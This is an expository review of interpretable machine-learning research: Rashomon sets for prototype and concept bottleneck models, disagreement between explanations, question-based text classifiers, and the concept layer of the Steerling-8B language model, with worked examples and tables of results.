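*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Proto-RSet, a method meant to let users correct a ProtoPNet, an interpretable network that compares image parts with stored prototypes. A user can easily spot a prototype that shows background instead of a bird, but removing it normally requires a specialist to retrain the network, possibly for days. Proto-RSet prepares a large set of good alternative networks in advance.

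Donnelly and colleagues make the problem manageable by holding the backbone and the prototypes fixed. Only the weights in the last layer vary. Finding the best last layer is then a logistic regression problem with a bowl-shaped loss. If w\* is the best set of weights, any other set w is in the Rashomon set when, approximately,

½ (w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*) ≤ θ

The matrix H records how steeply the loss curves upwards in each direction, and the tolerance θ is 10% of the lowest loss in most of the experiments. The weights within this tolerance form an ellipsoid. Zhong, Chen and colleagues used the same shape for additive models on tabular data.

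With 2,000 prototypes and 200 species, a full last layer has 400,000 weights, and H would have 160 billion entries. Donnelly and colleagues let each prototype count only towards its own species. That leaves 2,000 weights and a matrix of four million entries, which an ordinary computer can store easily.

To remove a prototype, the user sets its weight to zero. The models in the set with that weight at zero lie where a hyperplane cuts the ellipsoid. This intersection is itself an ellipsoid, so the user can remove more prototypes in the same way. If the hyperplane misses the ellipsoid, every model in the set uses the prototype, and the software warns the user.

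Deleting a prototype's weight can raise the loss less if the other weights are adjusted too. Suppose that two prototypes respond to similar parts of a bird and that each has a weight of 1 in the best model. Changing their weights by a and b raises the loss by ½(a² + b² + 1.8ab). Deleting the first weight alone (a = −1, b = 0) raises the loss by 0.5. If the second weight also rises to 1.9 (b = 0.9), the loss rises by only 0.095. With a tolerance of 0.1, only the second model is in the Rashomon set. Similarly, when Donnelly and colleagues removed one of a real network's prototypes for the Least Auklet, a small seabird, the weight of another rose from 5.0 to 9.0.

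A user can also require a prototype by setting a minimum for its weight. This condition keeps only the part of the ellipsoid on one side of a plane, which is no longer an ellipsoid. The software therefore handles removals first, then searches for the model with the lowest approximate loss among those that meet all the minimums. If that model is outside the approximate set, no model in the set meets the user's conditions.

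Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds, cars and dogs, with six backbones for each. Tuning each original network took 72 hours of computing on a graphics processor, while calculating its Rashomon set took less than 20 minutes. When they removed up to 100 prototypes at random, test accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, and each removal took at most a few seconds. Setting the unwanted weights to zero and refitting the others also preserved accuracy, but it took much longer and gave no warning about prototypes that the model needs. The method controls only training loss, so the evidence on new images comes from these tests.

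### The user test

To test whether untrained people could use the method, Donnelly and colleagues added a coloured square at a random position in a bird classifier's training photographs for 100 of the 200 species. Each of these species had its own colour, so the network could learn to recognise the square instead of the bird. The researchers then asked online participants to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square.

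Donnelly and colleagues had marked 27 prototypes as clearly faulty. They excluded anyone who found fewer than three of these, and anyone who removed more than two prototypes that came from photographs without a square, which left 31 of the 51 people who finished the task. The remaining participants took 33.6 minutes on average, including 2.1 minutes of computing. ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that retrains the network, needed 93.7 minutes of computing to process the same removals.

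| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| Set weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Set weights to zero, then retrain last layer | 8.4 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |

The participants removed 80.8 prototypes on average, three times as many as the 27 on the researchers' list. Some of the extra removals may have been justified, because the list included only the clearest cases. One participant found all 27, but the network still had seven prototypes that mostly showed a square when that participant finished. However, the rejection rule hardly limited mistaken removals from photographs that did contain a square, and Donnelly and colleagues found some of these among the same participant's choices.

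The study provides good evidence that laypeople can operate the tool, but much weaker evidence that they can tell which prototypes are faulty. The task was easy, since a bright square is far more obvious than, say, a twig that often appears behind one species. Removing the faulty prototypes did not make the network more accurate on validation photographs, which had no squares. The backbone had learned from the spoiled images, and Proto-RSet does not change the backbone.

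Donnelly and colleagues also edited a network that classifies skin lesions. Ten of its 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or repeated another prototype. They removed nine of the ten, and accuracy went from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software reported that the network needed the tenth, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy dropped to 57.9%.

They then added 25 new prototypes, taken from random patches of the training images. They removed nine of these because they showed mostly background, along with all ten of the original targets. The resulting network had 27 prototypes and the same 70.4% accuracy as at the start. The tenth prototype had been necessary only among models built from the first 21. A search of one model class can thus fail to find an acceptable model even though a slightly larger class contains one.

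### The Rashomon slice

In Proto-RSet, every model uses the same backbone and so extracts the same features. Feng and colleagues let the features differ as well. Their *Rashomon slice* is a small group of accurate models that are as different from one another as possible. These are concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then predict the label from those concepts. Feng and colleagues describe the slice as approximating a packing, the collection of well-separated good models in Semenova and colleagues' theorem.

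Training ten full networks takes a lot of memory, so all ten models in a slice share one pretrained backbone. It is a vision transformer, which takes the patches of an image as its inputs. Feng and colleagues freeze its weights and give each model its own small *adapters*. An adapter changes a frozen weight matrix W to

W + UV

where U is tall and narrow and V is short and wide. If W has 384 rows and 384 columns and the adapter has rank 8, U and V together have 6,144 numbers, compared with 147,456 in W. Each model also has its own linear layers for predicting the concepts and the label.

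The ten models train together. The training objective has three parts:

- the largest label loss among the ten models
- the largest concept loss among them
- a *diversity penalty*, which rises when the models give similar concept scores to the same image.

Using the largest losses prevents a few excellent models from compensating for a poor one. To save memory, training processes one model at a time when calculating the updates. On a dataset of animal photographs, ten models trained this way needed 2.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 37 gigabytes for ten separately trained networks, but they needed 176 passes through the data instead of 34.

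Feng and colleagues fully trained ten concept bottleneck models from different seeds and used the best one as the reference model. A model belonged to the collection if the sum of its label error and concept error was at most 0.03 above the reference model's. They describe this tolerance as about 1.5 percentage points for each error, but a model with the same concept error as the reference model could have a label error three points higher and still belong.

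All the slice's models were within the tolerance on the animals, the CIFAR-10 photographs and the birds. Feng and colleagues report that slice models usually met it on all five datasets. The slice's models matched or beat the other methods in label accuracy on the animals and CIFAR-10, though their concept accuracy on CIFAR-10 was slightly lower.

To measure diversity, they used SHAP, which assigns each input a share of the credit for a prediction. They listed each model's ten most important concepts and counted the distinct concepts across all the lists. Ten identical models would score 10, and ten models whose lists didn't overlap would score 100.

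| Dataset | Concepts | Rashomon slice | New seeds | Dropout | Shared-encoder ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2, 50 kinds of animal | 85 | 59 | 43 | 19 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 kinds of object | generated by a language model | 61 | 36 | 14 | 19 |
| CUB, 200 bird species | 312 | 63 | 51 | none in set | none in set |
| HAM10000, 7 skin diagnoses | 139 | 57 | 36 | none in set | none in set |
| CelebA, faces in 256 classes | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | none in set |

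The slice scored highest on the first four datasets, and CelebA had only six concepts. The models in the last column's ensemble share a concept encoder and differ only in their final classifier. The count includes only models within the tolerance, so a method with fewer successful models is at a disadvantage. However, the slice's models also differed more from one another than the other methods' models did on most of the pairwise measures.

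To recognise a beaver, for example, one model relied mainly on features that beavers lack, such as stripes and the ability to fly, while another gave weight to chewing teeth and small size. When Feng and colleagues reversed five of eight concepts for images of tigers, some models lost no accuracy and others lost up to 99.5 percentage points.

### Differences inside the concept scores

All these models can predict the same concepts accurately and still differ so much because a concept score is a positive or negative number, and concept accuracy depends only on its sign. Suppose one model gives three concepts the scores 4, −0.2 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2, −4 and 0.2. Both predict that the first and third concepts are present and the second is absent. But the cosine similarity of their scores, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, is only about 0.1. The diversity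 penalty uses this measure, so changing the size of the scores can lower the penalty even when the yes-or-no answers stay the same.

Concept leakage can also come from the size of a score. Feng and colleagues tested whether the diversity penalty made leakage worse on the animal dataset, and found that it did not. On average, a concept score in the slice carried extra information about the animal equal to 15.7% of the information needed to identify it, compared with 18.4% in similar models trained without the penalty. The remaining leakage is still large. With 50 kinds of animal, 15.7% is up to 0.9 bits per concept, and a true yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit.

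Leakage may matter even more on CelebA, where Feng and colleagues did not measure it. They defined the 256 classes by eight yes-or-no attributes but gave the models only six of them as concepts. Six yes-or-no answers can separate at most 64 classes, so a model can tell apart classes with the same six answers only if its scores also carry information about the two missing attributes.

The CelebA models also differed in fairness, although all ten were about equally accurate. Feng and colleagues measured how reliably each model recognised wavy hair in younger and older people, and the gap between the two groups ranged from 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points. They present choosing the fairest model as a way to improve fairness without losing accuracy. The improvement may be smaller on new data, because the lowest of ten measured gaps is partly luck. They recommend setting the selection criterion in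 advance and applying it to held-out data.

When Feng and colleagues enlarged the slice from 10 to 30 models on CIFAR-10, the losses tended to rise, and by 30 models two of the three diversity measures had fallen. All 30 models were still within the tolerance. CIFAR-10 may have a limited number of distinct good solutions, or there may be others that small adapters on one frozen backbone cannot reach.

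### Conflicting explanations of street scenes

Several good models can also give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) studied this for automated driving, using 2,131 short scenes from real traffic. The models received a graph of how the objects in each scene were placed and moving, for example that a pedestrian was close to the car, rather than pixels. They had to predict what the car would do, such as steer left or slow down, and identify the object that caused it.

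Spieker and colleagues studied boosted decision trees, which process each object separately, and graph neural networks, which process the whole scene at once. They kept the models of each type whose score on validation data was at least 95% of the best score for that type. All 100 boosted models and 32 of the 116 graph networks met this threshold. They then used SHAP to rank the features by their influence on each prediction.

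The measure of agreement was Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the models rank the features in the same order. If the rankings are unrelated, its expected value is 1 divided by the number of models, or 0.01 for the boosted trees and 0.03 for the graph networks.

| Models | Average W, all predictions | Average W, correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Graph networks | 0.07 | 0.14 |

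The graph networks agreed little more than unrelated rankings would. Their figure for correct predictions is hard to interpret because W is automatically 1 when only one model gets a scene right, and the highest value in this group was exactly 1.

The W of 0.40 understates the agreement among the boosted trees. W gives the order of the least important features as much weight as the order of the most important, and the trees mostly agreed on which few features mattered most. A driver who wants the main reason for a prediction may therefore get a fairly stable answer from the trees, but an engineer who examines the full ranking would not.

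Spieker and colleagues suggest that ambiguity comes from the problem itself as well as from the models. Some of it may come from the problem, since a car can have several good reasons to stop. But the large difference between the two groups indicates that the type of model matters a great deal. Spieker and colleagues also mention that the graph networks may have more capacity than the task needs, which would let them reach the same prediction through many different internal computations.

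Conflicting explanations are also common outside street scenes. Ganesh and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations of equally good models pointed to different features, and warn that this could confuse clinicians who use AI for diagnosis. Interpretable models show their reasoning directly, but the ambiguity remains. The beaver models, for example, are all concept bottleneck models, and each gives a different reason for the same answer.

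### Every search starts inside one class

None of these methods starts with black boxes and finds an interpretable model. Retraining a ResNet-50 from a new seed gives another ResNet-50, and dropout gives an altered copy of the same network. Proto-RSet produces only prototype networks, and the slice of the Rashomon set from Feng's team contains only concept bottleneck models. Donnelly's and Feng's teams show that there are many good models within a class that its designers already consider interpretable, but not that the much larger set of good black boxes contains an interpretable model.

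The choice of reference model limits the claim further. Donnelly and colleagues measure loss against the best last layer of one trained ProtoPNet, and Feng and colleagues measure it against another concept bottleneck model. Any gap between the reference and the best black box adds to the tolerance. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the joint concept bottleneck for birds was 2.4 points less accurate than the black box. If a slice used such a model as its reference, a member could be another three points less accurate, which would put it 5.4 points below the black box. Comparing an interpretable model directly with a matched black box avoids this problem.

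We also cannot conclude from a sample of black boxes that no interpretable model exists. Random changes to the weights of a VGG-16 have practically no chance of creating a layer of named concepts, so we should expect a hundred dropout networks to lack one whether or not an accurate concept bottleneck model exists.

Rudin's informal argument from large and varied Rashomon sets could connect the two classes. The experiments with seeds support its premise that good image networks are numerous and varied. But the packing theorem also assumes that each good black box has an interpretable model close to it, and none of these experiments measured that distance. Researchers could measure it by training black boxes from many seeds, fitting a prototype network to each one's predictions, and recording how often the two disagree on new images. Low disagreement for most black boxes would be direct evidence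 for the closeness assumption on that dataset. High disagreement would be harder to interpret, because the fitting method might have missed a closer prototype network.

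## Text classification with readable variables

Interpretable image models have to learn their readable variables during training, but a text classifier can use the words themselves, or answers to questions about the whole text, as its variables.

### Word counts

In a *bag of words*, each column holds how many times one vocabulary word appears in the text. Analysts often reweight these counts by *TF-IDF*, which multiplies each count by a factor such as ln(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. A word found in 100 of 10,000 reviews gets a factor of 4.6, and a word found in every review gets zero. A linear model predicts from a weighted sum of these columns. If training sets most of the weights to zero, the model is *sparse*, and people can read it as a short list of words.

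The counts discard word order. "The food was good, not bad" and "The food was bad, not good" contain the same six words once each, so any model that sees only word counts gives them the same score and gets one of them wrong. Adding a column for each pair of neighbouring words solves this case, since only the first sentence contains "not bad". It does not help with "The food was good and the service was bad" and "The service was good and the food was bad", which have the same words and the same eight neighbouring pairs, even though only the first diner liked the food. Longer phrases would separate them, but most long phrases are too rare for a model to learn their weights.

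On many practical tasks, word order matters little because the words alone indicate the category. *Baszta* (2026) compares logistic regression on TF-IDF features with HerBERT, a Polish transformer, for detecting several kinds of harmful text. HerBERT was *fine-tuned*, meaning that the pretrained network was trained further on labelled texts for the task. With every category weighted equally, logistic regression scored 0.868 and HerBERT 0.911 on texts like those in the training data, and 0.462 and 0.496 on a separate Polish collection. *Baszta* calls HerBERT's advantage on the separate collection modest, but the gap is larger when all decisions are pooled, which gives common categories more weight. HerBERT then scored 0.778 and logistic regression 0.642. Another system, Sójka, had the best category average on that collection at 0.619, about 16 points above logistic regression.

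A word-count model can even be more accurate than a neural one. On 1,008 items from six tasks, *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports 89.9% accuracy for TF-IDF classifiers and 84.2% for Laya, a fine-tuned neural text encoder. The comparison favours the word counts, because each task had its own TF-IDF classifier while a single Laya model handled all six. An encoder tuned separately for each task might have outperformed the TF-IDF classifiers. *A Fisher's exact test justification of the TF-IDF term-weighting scheme* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which a TF-IDF classifier was comparable to transformers on certain specialised texts, and the review *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (2025) describes a similar result.

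Word counts do much worse when the label depends on how the words fit together. In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) trained Naive Bayes, a simple word-count classifier, on about 250 texts per task. It classified 64.0% of film reviews correctly, compared with 82.4% for DeBERTa, a transformer fine-tuned on the same texts. Naive Bayes scored 36.8% on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. That is barely above the one third expected from guessing. DeBERTa scored 51.2% with so few examples, while the language model GPT-4, prompted with up to ten, reached 86.8%.

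The successful word-count models are also harder to read than a short word list. Those in *Baszta* and *Sirius-Tiamat* use single words, word pairs and fragments of up to five characters. A user can find the fragments that raised a score, but a fragment such as "ist" explains little. The results show that fairly simple functions can be accurate on some text tasks, but a sparse model might lose more accuracy.

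### Questions as columns

The main alternative uses a *large language model*, a transformer trained on a huge amount of text, to fill in a table. It has four steps:

1. A person or a language model writes a fixed list of questions and the allowed answers to each.
2. The language model reads every training text and answers every question. Each answer becomes a number in a column.
3. An analyst fits a readable model, such as a sparse linear model or a small tree, to the table.
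4. For a new text, the language model answers the same questions, and the readable model makes its prediction from the answers alone.

Suppose that the task is to decide whether a restaurant review is positive, and the questions are whether the reviewer liked the food, liked the service and plans to return. An answer is +1 for yes, −1 for no and 0 if the review does not mention it. Suppose also that the fitted model is

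score = 0.2 + 1.5 × food + 0.8 × service + 2.0 × return

and that a score above zero means "positive".

| Review | Food | Service | Return | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food was good, not bad. | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | Positive |
| The food was bad, not good. | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1.3 | Negative |
| Good food, but the waiter ignored us and we won't be back. | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1.1 | Negative |
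| The soup was cold, but the staff were so kind that we've booked again. | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1.5 | Positive |

The language model accounts for word order when it answers the questions, so the first two reviews now get different scores. A manager can read all four numbers in the formula and see that the third review lost 2.0 points because the diners would not return. The method is a concept bottleneck model for text, with a language model as the concept encoder. The manager still cannot see how the language model arrives at each answer.

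### Text bottleneck models

Ludan and colleagues automated the choice of questions. Their Text Bottleneck Model starts with no concepts. The algorithm searches for training texts that have similar answers so far but large prediction errors. In one example, a three-star review and a five-star review both praise the food and the atmosphere, so a model with only those two concepts cannot tell them apart. The algorithm gives such cases to GPT-4, which proposes a new concept, in this case menu variety. The algorithm keeps the concept if it improves predictions on a sample of the training texts. It repeats this process 30 times, so the final model has at most 30 concepts, and a linear layer uses them to make the prediction.

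The table gives accuracy on the nine classification tasks. The best black box is the most accurate of BERT (an older transformer), DeBERTa, GPT-4 with up to ten examples, and a fine-tuned GPT-3.5.

| Task | Word counts | Text bottleneck | Best black box | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 64.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0 |
| Sentence inference (SNLI) | 36.8% | 86.4% | 86.8% | 0.4 |
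| Product reviews | 68.4% | 97.2% | 98.0% | 0.8 |
| Sentiment of poems | 60.4% | 80.0% | 82.0% | 2.0 |
| Partisan news | 66.8% | 80.4% | 85.2% | 4.8 |
| News topics | 71.6% | 86.0% | 91.2% | 5.2 |
| Purpose of a citation | 51.2% | 72.4% | 77.6% | 5.2 |
| Patent categories | 28.2% | 46.4% | 60.4% | 14.0 |
| Fake news | 41.9% | 75.5% | 95.0% | 19.5 |

Three of the nine bottleneck models are in the Rashomon set when the best black box is the reference model and the tolerance is one percentage point. Most of the test sets had only 250 texts. At that size, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the true values of the small gaps could be larger or smaller than measured.

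On three other tasks, the models predicted a numerical rating. The bottleneck's mean squared error was 9% to 35% higher than the best black box's. Ludan and colleagues report an average difference of 8.7%, but that seems to be the absolute difference, 0.087 squared rating units, written as a percentage.

They suggest that sentiment suits the design because a reader can judge its parts separately. In fake news, the answer to one question can depend on another, since whether a claim is true may depend on when someone made it. A weighted sum of separate answers cannot represent that dependence. The fake-news questions were also hard to answer from the article alone. For the median fake-news concept, GPT-4 matched human raters 55% of the time, compared with 89% for restaurant reviews.

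High accuracy can also come from a concept that restates the task. Ludan and colleagues inspected the concepts for six datasets and judged that 15% of them directly performed the task. If one column records the answer to "Is this review positive?", that column contains the language model's own prediction, and the linear model merely repeats it. This differs from concept leakage because the column's name describes its contents accurately, but the user learns nothing about why the review is positive. Another 25% of the concepts repeated earlier ones.

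### Newer question-based classifiers

Ludan and colleagues used 2023 models and very small training sets. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) ran a more recent test in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*. They limited each classifier to ten yes-or-no questions and used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, to write and answer them. A logistic regression predicted the label from the answers. Over 15 rounds, they gave the language model the classifier's errors and the effect of removing each question, and it replaced the least useful questions.

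Each dataset had 500 examples, 400 for training and 100 for testing. The accuracies below are averages over three such splits. In the last column, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the label directly, without training examples.

| Dataset | TF-IDF | First ten questions | Refined questions | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics | 80.0% | 82.7% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| GoEmotions, 7 emotions | 31.3% | 34.7% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
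| HELOC, credit risk | 62.3% | 65.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

On AG News, the classifier using the refined questions scored 8.4 points lower than the language model that answered them. Ludan and colleagues' bottleneck also trailed on this dataset, by about five points, using up to 30 concepts and a different language model. Ten yes-or-no answers leave out much of an article's content, and Butler and colleagues note that this limits the design's ability to make fine distinctions.

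The instructions may also have limited Claude, which had to write concrete questions about specific words, phrases or sentence patterns and avoid subjective judgements. Many of the resulting questions are close to word lists, such as one about terms like "stocks", "revenue" and "merger" and another about words like "sad" and "heartbroken". This makes the columns easy to check but loses some of the language model's advantage over word counts, which may explain why the refined questions beat TF-IDF by only 1.3 points on news.

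The GoEmotions result is weak evidence that the interpretable model is near-optimal. The interpretable model's lead of 2.3 points over the black box is less than the standard error of about five points on a test of 100 comments, and the black box had no training examples. A fine-tuned transformer might do much better than either model.

The HELOC data are FICO credit records from the 2018 competition, written out as sentences. The refined questions mostly recover thresholds on the original columns, such as whether revolving debt is above 40. Logistic regression on those columns reached 73.1% in Rudin and colleagues' comparison, although it probably had far more training data. The language model alone did badly because it labelled about 80% of the applicants as risky. This result is a warning about using language models directly on numerical records, but it is not evidence about written language.

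A decision tree can use the same kind of question. In *ACT* (2025), each split is a yes-or-no question of at most 155 characters, and a text passes through about three questions on average in a tree of depth four. An ordinary tree on TF-IDF features splits on rules such as whether the weight of "nasal" is at most 0.238, and it handles negation, irony and rephrasing poorly. *ACT* scored higher than four other methods based on language models in 15 of 20 comparisons. It is also described as competitive with the fine-tuned transformers BERT and RoBERTa, which could still mean it is several points less accurate.

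Asking a large language model many questions about every text takes a lot of computation, so some designs train a smaller network to produce the scores. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) measures the similarity between each text and each concept with a sentence-embedding model, which represents sentences as lists of numbers. One layer learns to reproduce these similarity scores, and a linear layer predicts the class from the reproduced scores. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) use a small language model to find the concepts and add them one at a time, without concept labels from people or a large language model.

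One step in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* makes concept leakage likely. Before training the concept layer, the method sets a concept's score to zero when the concept and the text belong to different classes. If "praises the food" belongs to the positive class, for example, a negative review that praises the food gets a training score of zero for that concept. The layer therefore learns partly whether the food is praised and partly whether the whole review is positive, so its accuracy may overstate what the named concepts can achieve.

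### What the conversion loses

The black box's lead over a question-based classifier has two parts:

A(text) − A(sparse) = [A(text) − A(table)] + [A(table) − A(sparse)]

A(text) is the best accuracy any model can reach from the full text, A(table) is the best any model can reach from the answers alone, and A(sparse) is the accuracy of the readable model. A(text) − A(table) is the loss from converting text into answers, and A(table) − A(sparse) is the loss from requiring a readable model.

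The Rashomon set argument for tabular data applies to the second bracket. After the conversion, each column has a meaning, so a small tree over the columns is readable. With ten yes-or-no columns like those of Butler and colleagues, an analyst could run TreeFARMS and list every good tree within a chosen depth. But those trees would be good only compared with the best model on that table, which may be much less accurate than a black box that reads the full text.

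The conversion can also create what looks like label noise. The three-star and five-star reviews that both praise the food and the atmosphere become identical rows with different labels. No model trained on the table can predict the difference, although the full reviews contain the reason for it. The argument from noise implies that simple models should then do about as well as complex ones on the table. If a sparse model performs about as well as boosted trees on the answers, it may therefore be because the questions left out a lot of information.

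One can measure the first bracket by keeping the type of predictor fixed and changing only its input. In *ClinStructor*, K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025) did this for the task of predicting from hospital admission notes whether a patient would die in intensive care. A language model proposed 20 questions for each of 1,000 notes. After merging duplicates, the researchers kept the 50 questions that the model rated most important overall, and the model answered all 50 for every patient. Using 7,078 training patients, they fine-tuned each of eight smaller language models once on the raw notes and, separately, once on the answers.

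The best AUC fell from 0.889 to 0.860 when a Llama language model wrote the questions and answers, and from 0.882 to 0.869 when a Qwen model did. Across the eight predictors, the loss ranged from 0.013 to 0.043 and was largest for the smallest models. One predictor did almost as well with ten questions (0.849) as with 50 (0.854), but another reached only 0.741 with ten and needed 20 to reach 0.849.

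These losses are small, but they cover only the first bracket. The final predictor was still a fine-tuned language model, and the answers were free text, which preserves more detail than yes-or-no columns. K and colleagues suggest restricting the answers to numbers and categories so that a simple model could use them, though they think this might require many more questions and reduce accuracy. Death in intensive care is a noisy outcome, so a sparse model might do well on a table of such answers, but they did not test this.

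The tabular argument does not guarantee that a good list of questions exists. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes that concept-based text classifiers can be effective when their concepts suit the task, and the results above support this. The losses were negligible for film reviews, moderate for news topics and very large for fake news. An analyst can estimate the loss for a particular task only by building the table and comparing a model trained on it with a strong model that uses the full text.

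### Sets of explanations for records

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) introduces RashomonLLM, a method that combines language models and Rashomon sets to produce many explanations in plain language. However, its inputs are records of bank customers, transplant patients and clicks on live streams. Li limits the method to structured, tabular data and leaves text and images to future work.

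The method repeats three steps. A language model reads labelled records and writes a numbered list of rules, for example that a high balance raises the risk that a recent customer will leave. It then uses those rules to predict outcomes for other records. Finally, it revises the instructions for writing rules based on its errors. Li runs this loop starting from 50 differently worded prompts, each time hiding a random 20% of the variables, and keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the explanations.

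On the bank data, RashomonLLM predicted which customers would leave with 92.1% accuracy. The winning entry in a public competition reached 90.2%, a sparse decision tree 85.2%, and the same language model without explanations 90.3%. Good written rules can evidently help a language model predict from records. But the language model still makes the final prediction by applying the rules, so readable rules alone do not make the whole predictor interpretable.

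Li defines the *Rashomon explanation set* as the explanations that are within a distance θ of the true relationship in the data and lead to a near-optimal predictor. The proof that this set is not empty uses Semenova and colleagues' result about random draws from a model class. It also assumes that an explanation far from the truth cannot produce a near-optimal predictor. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the Rashomon effect. If every explanation behind a near-optimal model is within θ of the truth, then any two are within 2θ of each other, provided the distance obeys the triangle inequality. But on the FICO credit data, equally accurate models depended on quite different variables.

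RashomonLLM's rules refer to columns such as age and balance, which a review or a hospital note doesn't have. Before the method could be tried on text, someone would have to choose questions about each document and put the answers in a table. The method's success on bank records doesn't show how much information those answers would leave out.

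## Language models trained to expose concepts

A film review classifier only has to choose between two answers, and the text bottleneck models did so with at most 30 concepts. A language model has to assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and it has to do this again for each token it writes. One recent model has a vocabulary of 100,281 tokens.

A concept helps with this task only if it separates the candidate tokens. Knowing that a text is about cooking makes both "salt" and "sugar" more likely but doesn't help choose between them. The list of concepts would have to separate every pair of tokens that might compete somewhere, including "a" and "the". Seventeen yes-or-no variables are enough to give every token its own code, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072, but the codes wouldn't mean anything to a reader. Researchers know of no short list of meaningful concepts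 that can separate the tokens as well.

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has instead tried a very long list of concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's model Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion parameters and splits each prediction into contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. Guide Labs released the model in February 2026 and is the source of all the results below.

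### The Atlas concept library

Training such a model requires text with concept labels. Guide Labs built a labelling system called Atlas, which works in three stages:

1. Mistral Small, an open language model with 24 billion parameters, wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each of 44 million passages. Most passages were about 150 tokens long.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 groups by meaning, so that tags such as "missing pet" and "missing dog" could form one concept. After removing about 17,000 incoherent groups, naming the rest with Mistral Small and merging near-duplicates, the team had over 33,000 concepts.
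3. A smaller network learned to assign these concepts to passages. It then labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages.

The final list has 33,732 entries. All but 126 describe the content of a passage, and those 126 cover tone, references to demographic groups and a few matters relevant to AI alignment. The topic of a passage does little to help the model choose between "a" and "the", so some other part of the model probably has to carry much of the grammatical information.

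The labels are rough. Mistral Small, which had also written the tags and concept names, rated how strongly each assigned concept was present in held-out passages, and the average was 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5. Madsen and colleagues count a rating of 2 as a success, although the judge's instructions define 2 as "weakly present/tangentially related". Using the same model for both tasks does not seem to have inflated the ratings, because people who checked small samples from the first two stages gave ratings about 0.4 points higher.

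A human study tested whether the concept names mean anything to people. Nine annotators saw the words with the highest *lift* for each of 100 concepts, but not the concepts' names. A word's lift is its frequency in passages with the concept divided by its frequency in all passages. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses, a borderline one in 27%, and mostly noise in 17%.

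Eight annotators then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names scored an average of 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other annotators scored 3.50. The name of a different concept with a similar meaning scored 2.72, so the raters did not give high scores to every plausible name.

This is good evidence that Atlas can name a group of related words about as well as a person can. But it covers only 0.1% of the library, and it is not evidence about Steerling, because the annotators judged words from labelled text and never saw what a concept does inside the model. To test that, Madsen and colleagues listed the tokens that each concept makes most likely in Steerling and again used Mistral Small as the judge, asking it to rate how well the tokens matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of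 5, between "partially" and "mostly".

### The concept layer

A transformer summarises the text around each position in a vector *h*, which in Steerling has 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model uses this vector directly to score every token. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + kₙKₙ

û = u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + … + uₘUₘ

ε = h − k̂ − û

Each named concept has a learned vector Kᵢ, and kᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the model detects the concept. Uⱼ and uⱼ are the corresponding vectors and numbers for 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels. The *residual*, ε, is the part of h that neither set of concepts accounts for.

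The score of a token y is the dot product of h̄ with that token's own vector, W_y, so it splits in the same way:

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

A fixed formula then turns all the scores into probabilities. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one token.

The model is trained to predict hidden tokens and to detect the concepts that Atlas assigned to each passage. The unnamed part is also trained to reproduce whatever the labelled concepts leave out of h, and to carry different information from the named part. Dropout removes some of the residual at random during training, 10% at first and 30% later, to keep the model from relying on it too heavily.

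An example with two-number vectors shows how the split works. The text so far is "The chef added a pinch of", and h is (3, 2). The vector for "salt" is (2, 1) and the vector for "sugar" is (2, 0).

| Part | Vector | Score for "salt" | Score for "sugar" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking: 0.9 × (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Chemistry: 0.1 × (1, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
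| Unnamed concept: 0.8 × (0.5, 1) | (0.4, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Residual | (0.7, 1.1) | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

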